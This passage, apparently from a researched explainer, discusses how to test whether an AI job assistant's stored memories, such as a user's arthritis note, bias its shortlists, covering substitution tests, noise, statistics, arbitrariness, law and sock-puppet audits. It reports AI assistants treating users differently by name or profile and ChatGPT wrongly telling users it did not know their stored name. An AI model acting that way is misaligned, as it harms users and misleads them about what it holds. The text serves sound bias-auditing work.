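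The test should include a third version with a harmless note, such as "plays the piano", because any added personal detail can change a model's answers. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of telling seven models about a user's age, sex or race. In one task, the models judged whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly. Adding any of these cues made them less accurate, by up to seven percentage points.

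These invented results give the share of searches in which Ana makes the shortlist:

| Arthritis note | Piano note | No note | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 70% | The arthritis note costs her recommendations |
| 20% | 20% | 70% | Any added note costs her recommendations |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | The note makes no difference to this search |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | Something else keeps her off the list |
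| 85% | 70% | 70% | The note helps her |

If the arthritis note lowers Ana's chances and the piano note does not, she has good evidence that the system acted on the arthritis note. Weerts and colleagues call this proxy use, and her file alone could not establish it. If both notes lower her chances equally, her complaint is about arbitrariness, and a claim of disability discrimination would probably fail.

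Equal rates do not completely rule out unfair treatment. The note may never have reached the model, because the system selects stored material to suit each request. Or information about the arthritis may have reached the model in every version, because deleting a saved memory does not delete the conversation in which Ana mentioned it. The tester should remove both the memory and the conversation, and check in a log what the model received.

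If Ana almost never makes the list, the test cannot detect harm from the note, because her chances can hardly fall any further. The tester could repeat the test with a vacancy that suits her better. If her chances then differ between the versions, the note matters. If they stay low, she should look for another cause, such as her age or her commute setting.

Even a clear result applies only to the version tested, which may not be the one from March.

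### Where the method came from

Most research on fairness in AI has concerned people whom a system ranks or describes, such as job applicants. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, studies fairness towards the person using the chatbot, which it calls first-person fairness. Ana needs both kinds of fairness because she is the user when the assistant advises her about jobs and one of the people ranked when a recruiter asks it for candidates.

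The researchers took 1.1 million opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations and had six models answer them as if the user had a different name. A name was the most common single memory in ChatGPT, so the researchers were changing a stored fact, much as Ana would. One of the six models, GPT-4o, also compared the answers given to users with typically male and female names, or with names typical of different racial groups. For example, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

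Because answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the reverse cases. Suppose a chatbot suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of random pairs, the woman gets teaching and the man gets engineering. In another quarter the reverse happens, so the net rate is zero.

The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality between the groups. On random requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model except the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose rate exceeded 2% when it was asked to write stories. These averages are reassuring about ordinary chats, but a few people could still be seriously affected. The study covered only gender and four racial groups, so it has no results on age or disability. OpenAI was also testing its own products with its own model as the judge.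 Human raters mostly agreed with that model about gender, but much less about Hispanic names.

One user had asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The answers differed between male and female names, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". The platform's expert could make Ana's result disappear with a similar change, so Ana should choose several wordings in advance and report the results for all of them.

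The result can also depend on where the test puts the information. In GPT-4o mini, stereotype ratings were about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's Memory as when it was in Custom Instructions, a profile that users write themselves. Eloundou and colleagues published the text that passes Custom Instructions to the model, so outsiders can test any profile, including one that mentions a disability. But outsiders could not reproduce Memory exactly this way, so their tests might underestimate the effect of a note stored there.

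### Choosing what to change

A name is only one sign of who a user is. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, extended the OpenAI work into a general method called Situated Interaction Auditing. It measures how signals about a user change the answer to an otherwise identical request. The researchers distinguish three kinds:

- implicit markers, such as a name or a neighbourhood, from which a model can infer a trait;
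- writing style, including dialect and formality;
- stated identity, such as "I was diagnosed with depression".

An assistant's memory can hold all three. Ana's remark about arthritis is a stated fact, which a tester can easily remove. Nobody recorded her age as a single fact, so to test whether it affected how the system treated her, a tester would have to change her graduation year, the dates of her first jobs and perhaps her turns of phrase.

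The method has five design rules. Testers should:

- keep the request the same, word for word unless the wording is itself the signal;
- use signals that real users give;
- test signals both separately and together;
- imitate real use, with several exchanges where possible;
- measure several features of the answer, since unequal treatment may show in its tone or detail.

Abeliuk and colleagues also advise choosing the measures in advance, because someone who tries enough of them will eventually find a difference by chance.

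They tried the method with Chilean names, which can signal gender and social class. Each message began with "My name is" in Spanish and then asked for advice in one of nine areas. Across 118 invented users and three models, most differences were small and not statistically significant. The clearest differences were in advice about employment.

When GPT-4o mini gave employment advice, its answers to users with high-status names were more positive by 0.48 standard deviations, about half the typical spread between answers. A model acting as judge also rated these answers as more helpful, by 0.26 standard deviations. Answers to users with low-status names contained more cautious phrases and more emphatic ones, which the researchers read as a patronising tone.

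Another model, Qwen-2.5, showed the opposite of the main result, giving more positive answers to users with low-status names. The newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. So if Ana's platform changed models in March, a test on the old model may not show which group the new one favours. The researchers did not correct for the full number of comparisons across areas, models and measures, so the employment findings need to be replicated.

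### Different signals, different answers

Abeliuk and colleagues expect different kinds of signal to produce different results. Two large studies found that they do, even when the signals are meant to indicate the same group.

Weeber and colleagues tested whether models treated users differently by age, gender and race on eight tasks, for 24 combinations in total. They found significant differences in one combination when the hidden instructions included a name typical of a group, and in 20 when the user's message stated the trait outright. Real people's past conversations, the most realistic signal, led to differences in nine. The researchers warn that outright statements may exaggerate how much models adjust to users in ordinary use.

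They also found that information in the user's message had more influence than the same information in the hidden instructions. Neumann and colleagues had found the opposite. The two studies used different tasks and models, and neither result necessarily holds for Ana's platform.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. The tests signalled race and gender through past conversations, and through names and direct statements presented as stored memories. They also signalled race through dialect. The result from an individual signal differed from the majority result about which group did better in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. A tester who used only one signal could therefore be wrong about which group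 a system favours.

Part of the reason is that models recognise some signals better than others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it recognised 99.3% of users when a stored note described them as Black. It recognised between 8.6% and 35.6% from their names, depending on the list of names, and under 2% from past conversations. Signals also carry other information. A name can suggest social class, and a past conversation adds length and new topics.

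This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know how a model treats Black users in general. It is less serious for Ana's disability claim, because she wants to know what one stored sentence did. She should test that exact sentence in the place where the platform kept it. For her age claim, where no single sentence is in dispute, she should use several signals, as both research teams advise.

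### Can anyone change only a person's race or sex?

Some scholars object to the idea behind these tests. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues against the usual model of discrimination, which measures the difference in how others treat two people who are identical except for race. Race affects so much of a person's life that it is unclear what else about the two people could be identical.

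*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the objection with a case from the 1970s. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within individual departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A standard causal analysis holds the choice of department fixed and tests whether sex still affects admission.

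That analysis assumes modularity, meaning that one causal link can change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that choice of department is not a separate effect of sex, because society's association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. They compare isolating an effect of sex in this way to removing papal infallibility, Sunday Mass and the resurrection from Catholicism, and then asking what effect being Catholic has on its own.

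They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The decision is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong, because earlobes do not affect people's standing in society. For Kohler-Hausmann, discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an act and judges it, and a causal test cannot supply the judgement.

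Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that many useful experiments don't change anyone's race. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented CVs with typically white or Black names. The CVs with white names received 50% more callbacks. They changed only a signal of race, but the result was still good evidence of racial discrimination. Weinberger adds that this method works only where the decision-maker detects race in some way. Such an experiment would not capture all the ways earlier discrimination had affected a real applicant's qualifications.

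Others say such experiments change the decision-maker's perception of race. Weinberger finds this too narrow, partly because a test can reveal discrimination without identifying who perceived what. Language models raise another difficulty for the perception view. Tonneau and colleagues found that one model, OLMo-2, never identified users as Black from African American dialect, yet its answers changed more in response to that dialect than the other two models' answers did. If its outputs about users' race accurately reflect whether it classified them by race, a model can treat a group differently without classifying anyone as a member of it.

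Another reply is to accept that race acts through many routes and ask which of them are fair. An analyst using path-specific effects might allow an influence through qualifications but not one through a neighbourhood. Kusner and colleagues allow for such versions of their definition, and Phenomenal World (2019) discusses whether these versions could answer Kohler-Hausmann. Someone still has to decide which routes are fair, because the mathematics cannot determine this.

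Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, ask researchers who test for discrimination to state what they think race is and what fair treatment would require. For example, a study of prosecutors might hold defendants' criminal records and social class fixed to isolate the effect of race. But a prosecutor who sees a defendant as Black may form beliefs about that defendant's record and class, so the study would remove part of the effect it set out to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not say that testing for discrimination is impossible.

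The objection barely weakens the test of Ana's arthritis note, because that test changes a sentence the system stores. It applies more strongly to her career break. The platform will want to compare her with healthy people who also took a long break. Ana will reply that interrupted work is part of living with arthritis, so the fair comparison is with people who never had to stop. An experiment can measure either difference, but a court has to decide which comparison the law requires.

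### When a remembered fact is relevant

The clearest evidence of a fault is a changed answer to a question whose answer should not depend on the user. For other questions, a change may only mean that personalization is working.

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must choose what he most likely feels. The right answer is joy, whoever is asking. Reviewers removed nine of the 42 questions because their right answers might reasonably vary between people. The researchers then added profiles of invented users to the models' memory, some wealthy and well connected, others facing poverty or other barriers.

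The profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.9% to 80.1% with advantaged users and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.8% to 81.6% and 76.6%, respectively. GPT-OSS 20B was the exception and improved by about six points with both groups. The profiles were much longer than Ana's note, and companies have since replaced many of these models. Still, a platform cannot assume that its system will ignore irrelevant facts about a user.

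Fang and colleagues also trained two small models to ignore irrelevant profiles, using 500 examples. In one, privileged users went from an advantage of 5.5 percentage points to a disadvantage of 2.3 points. In the other, the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became somewhat worse at following instructions. In a Title VII case, a claimant could cite this kind of training as a less harmful alternative.

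Relevance is harder to judge in Ana's case. If she asks the assistant for vacancies, it may help her by leaving out jobs that involve heavy lifting. Eloundou and colleagues describe a similar dispute over whether a chatbot should ignore the groups that a user's name suggests. Some argue that it should, because a name is an unreliable guide to those groups, while others argue that some adjustment may give users more of what they want. Abeliuk and colleagues warn that giving everyone equal answers could remove useful differences along with unfair ones.

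Many remembered facts are relevant to a recommendation but are also proxies for protected traits. Suppose Ana told the assistant that she cannot work on Wednesday afternoons because she has physiotherapy. That limits which jobs she can take, but it also reveals a health problem. A tester could keep her hours the same and change the reason to a choir rehearsal. If she then gets more recommendations, the platform cannot attribute the difference to her availability.

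The tester can also vary the job, searching once for a bookkeeper who works at a desk and once for a bookkeeper who also carries boxes of stock. If the arthritis note lowers Ana's chances only for the job with boxes, the system may be responding to a real requirement. The platform would still have to explain why it assumed that she couldn't do the work, even with an adjustment such as a trolley. If the note lowers her chances equally for the desk job, the effect is much harder to defend as personalization.

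The platform's instructions to its assistant may help Ana. The message that Eloundou and colleagues published included instructions that a user's profile was "not relevant to 99% of requests" and that ChatGPT should acknowledge it only when a request was directly related. If Ana's platform gives its assistant a similar instruction and the note still lowers her chances of a desk job, she can argue that the system used her health information in a way its makers had told it not to.

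## How can bias be told apart from chance?

Suppose an expert helping Ana runs the same search twice on a copy of the platform's system, once without the arthritis note and once with it. Ana makes the shortlist only when the note is left out. The note may be the reason, but such a system can also give different answers to identical requests.

Researchers call the rate at which this happens the noise floor. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite tests of a clinical AI agent that changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about moving patients to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. If changing a patient's race altered 15% of the decisions about controlled drugs, that alone would not be evidence of bias. The expert therefore has to measure the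 noise floor for Ana's own search.

Decisions in close cases are the most likely to change by chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, five times on the same grading tasks. About 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once, all in cases where Jev's probability was close to 50%. But a small bias also changes outcomes mostly in close cases, so the expert cannot leave them out.

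The order in which a model reads its options also affects its choice. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that reordering the options mostly changes which of its few favoured options the model picks. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models rank groups of four candidates. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any difference in race or sex they measured.

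Rewording a question usually adds variation beyond what repeating it produces. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models about stereotypes. The answers were inconsistent in 6.3% of cases when they asked the same question three times, and in 10.5% when they used three equivalent wordings. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing the same odds as a gain or as a loss changed models' advice on health, money and law more often than repeating the question did.

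### One complaint in 36 styles

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured bias and chance in one experiment, using American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles and were told to keep every fact. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status.

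Three systems then decided whether each version deserved money, some other action (such as correcting the customer's records) or nothing. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, two small OpenAI models, each chose one remedy. Jev gave every remedy a probability, and Priest turned these probabilities into decisions by setting a threshold for awarding money.

Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then tested hypotheses fixed in advance on 1,000 held-out complaints, which no model had yet rewritten or judged. A pattern that appeared by chance in the first set would probably not reappear in the second.

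Among the held-out complaints, those written in older, college-educated or higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies. The largest difference in how often a system awarded money was 0.47 percentage points, between GPT-4o-mini's responses to college and high-school styles.

Individual decisions were much less consistent. GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint written in different styles 3.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% for Jev. For 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini's decision was not the same across all 36 versions.

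Priest used several controls to find out where the variation came from. For Jev, the table shows how much probability, on average, would have to move between remedies to make two results identical:

| What changed between the two results | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 points |
| Order of the options, reversed | 5.8 points |
| Wording, with the same style of writer | 9.1 points |
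| Wording and style of writer | 9.2 points |

Changing the apparent writer added almost nothing to the effect of rewording. The systems did respond to the complaints' content, however. Priest also edited the facts to strengthen or weaken the complaints, for example by adding a documented bank error or by making the problem the customer's own mistake. The difference between the strengthened and weakened complaints was 49 to 387 times each system's largest style gap.

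### What this means for one complainant

Suppose 1,000 complaints are each sent to GPT-4o-mini in two randomly chosen styles. The model awards money in 8.6% of cases, so about 86 of the first versions succeed. About 38 pairs get different decisions, and in half of those (19), only the first version succeeds. So roughly 22% of the people who received money (19 of 86) would have been refused it if they had written in the other style.

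Suppose those 38 pairs differed only in education. A gap of 0.47 points would then mean that about 21 of the changed decisions favoured the college style and 17 favoured the high-school style. If a man rewrites a rejected complaint in more educated prose and then gets paid, he has shown that the wording mattered. But he has almost no evidence that the system favours educated people, because the opposite result is nearly as common.

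The bias can still matter to a regulator. Across all 3,000 complaints, GPT-4o-mini awarded money 0.84 percentage points less often to complaints written in low-status styles than to those in high-status styles. At that rate, a million low-status complaints would receive about 8,400 fewer payments than a million high-status ones.

Reducing the gaps between groups may not make individual decisions more consistent. When Priest had a model rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision, GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps fell by 94% and 87%. But two of Jev's gaps reversed direction, and individual decisions did not become clearly more consistent. A company could therefore show that it had nearly eliminated a group gap even though its customers' results still depended on how they phrased their complaints.

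The percentages may not carry over to Ana's platform. Language models imitated the groups' writing, and real people may write differently. Priest did not vary race, sex, disability or dialect, and had no correct remedies to check the decisions against. Some rewrites also changed the facts. Two other models checked all the versions of 40 complaints, and one flagged important changes in 3.3% of the versions and the other in 11.7%. Among the versions that passed the check, though, decisions about money differed almost as often as before.

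### Repeating Ana's search

The expert can separate the note's effect from chance by running both versions of the search many times. Suppose Ana makes the shortlist in 45 of 100 runs without the note and 30 of 100 with it. That is 75 of 200 overall, or 0.375, so the test used earlier for men's and women's selection rates gives

$$z = \frac{0.45-0.30}{\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625 \left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 2.2$$

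The same percentages from only 20 runs of each version would show nothing reliable:

| Without the note | With the note | z | p | Plausible range for the note's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.33 | from 45 points worse to 15 points better |
| 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 2.2 | 0.03 | from 2 to 28 points worse |

The p-value of 0.03 means that if the note had no effect, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 3% of the time. It does not mean there is a 3% chance that the note had no effect. The p-value of 0.33 does not rule out an effect either. If the note lowered Ana's chances from 45% to 30%, a test with 20 runs of each version would miss that drop about five times out of six. The expert would need about 160 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

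The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the system saves its first answer and repeats it, 100 runs contain no more information than one. The expert should check for this and alternate between the two versions so that a change in the system during the test affects both equally.

The expert should also use each chosen wording of the recruiter's request equally often with and without the note, and compare results within each wording. Uneven comparisons can mislead. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black and white names on the same applications, rewording their instructions shifted the models' ratings against applicants with Black names by only 0.01 points on a five-point scale. The shift had seemed to be 0.32 points when the names were on different applications.

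Even a reliable gap does not show which shortlists Ana missed because of the note. She misses the shortlist in 70 of 100 searches with the note and would miss it in 55 without it. If the note never helps her, it causes 15 of the 70 misses, or 21%. The platform can therefore say of any single miss that she would probably have missed the shortlist anyway. Ana can reply that the lower chance is itself worse treatment, and that over 40 similar searches she would lose about six places because of it.

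These rates would not explain why no recruiter had contacted her at all. If she has a 30% chance of making each shortlist, the probability of missing 20 in a row is less than one in a thousand. If nobody has contacted her after 20 searches, recruiters may be seeing her name and passing over it, or the test may have failed to reproduce whatever is keeping her off the shortlists.

### False alarms from testing many traits

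Suppose the expert tests not only the arthritis note but also Ana's surname, her postcode and 17 other details. If the system ignores all 20, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Ana's p-value of 0.03 would meet the usual 5% threshold if the expert had planned to test only the arthritis note. As the best of 20 results, it is very weak evidence, because 20 tests would produce at least one p-value that low nearly half the time even if there were no real effects. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25%, or 0.0025.

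Young and Matthews compared how 17 models assessed pain in patients of different races and sexes. Their larger study made 1,386 comparisons, so about 69 would have looked significant by chance if the models treated everyone alike. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significant. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of those was significant after correction either. In one, models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than applicants with white names, a difference that would just have passed the usual significance test if it had been the only comparison.

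Correction also makes real bias easier to miss, so a company that reports "no significant bias" should say how large a bias it could have detected. Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to give strong painkillers in their smaller study. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by planting artificial disparities in the rankings. It recovered 0.48 of a planted half-place difference but was unreliable for the smallest differences. Ana's expert could run a similar check by removing her bookkeeping qualification, which should lower her chances. If the results don't change, the test probably cannot detect the effect of a note either.

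Before starting, the expert should write down which note to test, the wordings, the number of runs, what counts as a recommendation and the threshold for significance. A lawyer can keep a dated copy. The number of runs is fixed in advance so that the expert doesn't stop as soon as the result looks good. Someone who checks the results at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. Sequential tests avoid this problem because they allow for repeated checking.

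The platform's expert could search for settings that make a gap disappear. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) tested a language model that predicted from census records whether people had jobs. The fairness check set a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap between men's and women's selection rates. The model failed with a gap of 5.7 points when the computer used precise arithmetic, and passed with a gap of 4.2 when the computer used a common compressed format. The difference was within the margin of error, so neither result was secure. If possible, the two sides should agree on the settings before anyone runs the test.

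### Is an arbitrary decision unfair in itself?

Suppose the full test shows that the arthritis note makes no difference, but that Ana appears in only 45% of identical searches. She has no evidence of discrimination, but she may still feel that chance should not decide whether employers see her.

Chance can also enter through the choice of model. Equally accurate models can give the same person different results, which is called predictive multiplicity. If two models each misclassify 10 of 100 applicants, with no overlap, then 20 people's results depend on which model the company buys. The models' equal accuracy gives the company no reason to prefer the one that rejects Ana.

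Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two such models for a selective American university, using slightly different historical data. Each model sorted applicants into ten ranked bands, and more than 70% of applicants fell into a different band under one model than under the other. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that about 20% of predictions on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, were arbitrary across retrained models. But disagreement is not always so common. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that similarly accurate models agreed far more often than in the theoretical worst case.

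*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) discusses the argument that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs nobody. On this view, an employer with a poor method of finding bookkeepers mainly harms itself, and Ana has no right to make it pursue its own interests efficiently. She has a complaint if it rejects her for her race or breaks a promise about how it will choose, but then the wrong is the discrimination or the broken promise.

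By the same argument, arbitrariness is different on a large scale. Ana loses one job if one employer dislikes the layout of her CV, but she may be shut out of her profession if thousands of employers use an assistant that has learned to penalize that layout. Excluding someone from so much needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. On this view, a permanent 0% chance for no good reason is worse than a 45% chance in every search, and companies should choose at random among equally good models so that the same people do not always lose.

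*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* replies that, in medicine at least, patients arguably have a right to consistent treatment based on evidence, so even one arbitrary decision can wrong them. This standard is harder to apply to hiring, because if 50 equally good candidates apply for ten jobs, 40 must be turned down. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) suggests that if qualifications give people a claim to be selected, equally qualified people should have an equal chance, which favours a lottery. However, members of the public surveyed by Meyer et al. (2024) strongly disliked choosing at random between equally good models.

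Human judgement can also limit the harm. At the university, Lee and colleagues randomly varied which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. But the officers had access to every application and did not use the score as a cut-off, whereas a recruiter who sees only ten names cannot reconsider Ana if the assistant has left her out.

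### Does the law give a remedy?

Ana has no general legal right to a consistent decision from a private company. American courts can overturn federal agencies' "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, but that rule doesn't apply to a job platform. If the platform promised to judge everyone by stated criteria, she may have a contract claim. In the EU, she may be able to demand a human review under the GDPR without showing discrimination. A review might correct one result, but the system would be just as erratic in the next search.

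Discrimination law may help if arbitrary decisions affect a protected group more. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) trained sets of similarly accurate models on 2,779 records of applicants to Canadian companies. The models disagreed more often about applicants recorded as female. A hiring tool could therefore select men and women at the same rate but be less predictable for women, making it harder for them to decide which jobs to apply for or how to improve their chances.

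Ganesh and colleagues argue that this extra unpredictability is a disadvantage under Canadian law, and that the employer should have to justify it. They cite no case in which a court has accepted the argument. They conclude that discrimination law does not cover arbitrariness that falls on individuals regardless of group, even when one system dominates a whole industry. They suggest that competition law might help by preventing a single hiring model from controlling the market.

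Predictive multiplicity could be more useful to a claimant who already has evidence of disparate impact under Title VII and needs to identify a less harmful alternative. If many models are equally accurate, one of them may treat her group better. To find it, she would probably need either an expert with access to the company's training data or a court order making the company search.

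## What can test accounts for invented users show?

The most controlled substitution test needs a copy of the platform's system, which Ana doesn't have. In a sock-puppet audit, her expert tests the live product instead. The expert signs up as several invented bookkeepers, and some of them mention arthritis to the assistant. The expert then searches for bookkeepers from an employer account and records who appears.

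### From paired testers to invented accounts

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to the 1970s, when economists at the US housing department developed tests for racial discrimination by landlords. In a typical paired test, a Black tester and a white tester with matching incomes ask about the same flat. But no two people differ only in race, and testers who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it. Researchers studying employers therefore often send written applications that are identical except for the name.

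Sandvig and colleagues proposed doing the same to online platforms. They noted that the early housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, while auditing a platform means accusing one company, which will probably fight back. They also thought the legal risk would make invented accounts impractical in many important situations, and preferred to pay real people to run the searches.

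A year later, the computer scientists Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta published a study of job advertisements. They started 1,000 fresh browsers and randomly assigned 500 to be "male" and 500 to be "female" in Google's ad settings. Every browser visited the same employment websites, then loaded a news site and recorded the advertisements that Google placed there. Advertisements for a coaching service that promised executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group. The most common version of the advertisement reached 402 of the male browsers and 60 of the female ones.

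Chance could not plausibly explain such a gap, and the random assignment ruled out most other explanations. But the researchers could not tell who had caused it. The coaching company might have targeted men, other advertisers might have outbid it to reach women, or Google's software might have learned that men clicked more often. An audit of Ana's platform could likewise show that it treats two kinds of user differently, but not whether the developer, the deployer or recruiters' past choices explain the difference.

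### How to build an invented bookkeeper

Google's advertisements required little more than a setting and some browsing. An assistant with memory needs a user with a past. The expert would work through these steps:

1. Write a biography for a bookkeeper like Ana, with the same experience, commute and type of job in mind.
2. Open 20 accounts with different names and small variations in the biography.
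3. Choose at random which ten will mention arthritis. The other ten mention something harmless, such as piano lessons.
4. Hold the same conversations from every account over several weeks.
5. Check what the assistant has stored about each user.
6. Run the same employer searches for both groups at the same times, and compare how often each account appears.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) compare the average results of accounts that behave by the same rule but show the platform a different signal. In Ana's case, the calculation would be

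$$\text{effect of the remark} = \bar{Y}_{\text{arthritis}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{piano}}$$

$\bar{Y}$ is a group's average result, such as the share of shortlists that include its accounts. The invented users in both groups must follow the same rule of behavior. If the users with arthritis also wrote shorter messages, the test could not separate the effect of the illness from the effect of message length.

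The same rule can still produce different conversations. Suppose the assistant suggests fewer jobs to the users with arthritis, who then have fewer jobs to discuss. After a month, their histories differ from the other users' in many ways. If the users follow a fixed script, the test isolates the effect of the remark. If they respond to what the assistant offers, the test also captures disadvantages that build up over time, which is closer to what Ana may have experienced. The expert should decide in advance which effect to measure.

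### What memory adds to the work

Morosini and colleagues, whose accounts were all new, warn that a platform may weigh profile details differently for established users, so a month-old test account may not be treated like the one Ana has used for two years. The expert can't wait two years for the test accounts to age, because Ana's deadline for filing an EEOC charge would pass first. Ana can file without the test, but any test results will come from young accounts.

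The expert also needs to verify each account's history. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020) treats training the profiles and verifying them as separate requirements. With an AI assistant, the expert can open the list of saved memories and ask the assistant what it remembers. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, begins with both checks.

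An assistant's answer about what it knows of a user is not enough on its own. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had ChatGPT users ask it for their name. ChatGPT told 39% of those who had entered a name in its settings that it did not know their name. *FORGETMENOT* describes how an assistant may also store personal details from text that a user pastes in for a routine task. If an expert pastes someone else's CV into an invented bookkeeper's account as a sample, the assistant could record that person's career as the bookkeeper's.

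One test can affect another in three ways. The original conversation can remain in an account after a note is deleted, so the two versions need separate accounts. The employer's assistant may learn from the first search and change the results of the second, so the expert should use new employer accounts or randomise the order. The invented candidates can also compete with each other for ten places or look like duplicates. If the platform lets users hide their profiles, the expert can make one visible at a time.

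Companies' experiments can spoil the comparison too. Suppose the platform is testing a new ranking method on half its users. If the expert has only one account with arthritis and one without, there is a 50% chance that the two get different methods. A hundred searches would then show a consistent gap that had nothing to do with arthritis. With ten accounts in each group and independent random assignment, the chance that one whole group gets the new method and the other whole group gets the old one is about two in a million. Partial imbalances remain likely, but they show up as variation between accounts in the same group. The expert should therefore count accounts, not searches, when judging how much evidence there is.

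### Eight hundred real users

Invented users are useful only if the system treats them much as it treats real ones. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) tested this with 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each group had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 questions and returned the answers. Nine questions each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies the user might like. The other four were test questions about medicine and ethics.

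The researchers also sent the questions to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an API, a connection that lets software send requests directly to a model. These queries were stateless, meaning that the model had no information about earlier conversations. The researchers then added one of three kinds of simulated user:

- a stranger's past conversation, chosen at random;
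- a stranger's past conversation, chosen because it resembled the question;
- a written profile, such as a mayor who wants better public health services, with a few personal details.

When asked for companies, the stateless models recommended Tesla 93% of the time and the clothing company Patagonia 91% of the time. In real users' sessions, those figures were 35% and 37%. Real users also received more varied answers on all nine recommendation questions. Among the simulated users, only those with written profiles generally matched or exceeded that variety.

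The pattern also appeared on questions with a correct answer. On one medical question, real users' sessions produced all four possible answers. Only the written profiles came close to that spread, and they still led to the right answer more often than the real sessions did. The researchers also gave ten simulated users a longer test of 514 questions. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer after seeing a stranger's conversation that it had never given in ten stateless attempts. A history unrelated to the question can therefore change the answer, so the expert can't assume that Ana's old conversations had no effect.

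The study has limits. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it, partly because some did not want to log in to a chatbot account. Participants also did not always follow the instruction to start a new chat each time. Of the 32 working conversation links that the researchers checked, four contained earlier messages.

More seriously, the real users, unlike the simulated ones, had personal histories and used the finished chat product instead of the API. Some of the difference over Tesla may have come from the product.

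### What the product adds

An audit by Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, shows that results from a chat product can differ from those from the matching API. The researchers opened 11 new accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, switched off memory, and sent identical questions through the chat products and the APIs. Their software waited until every session was ready and then submitted the question everywhere within seconds, to keep an update from affecting only one side.

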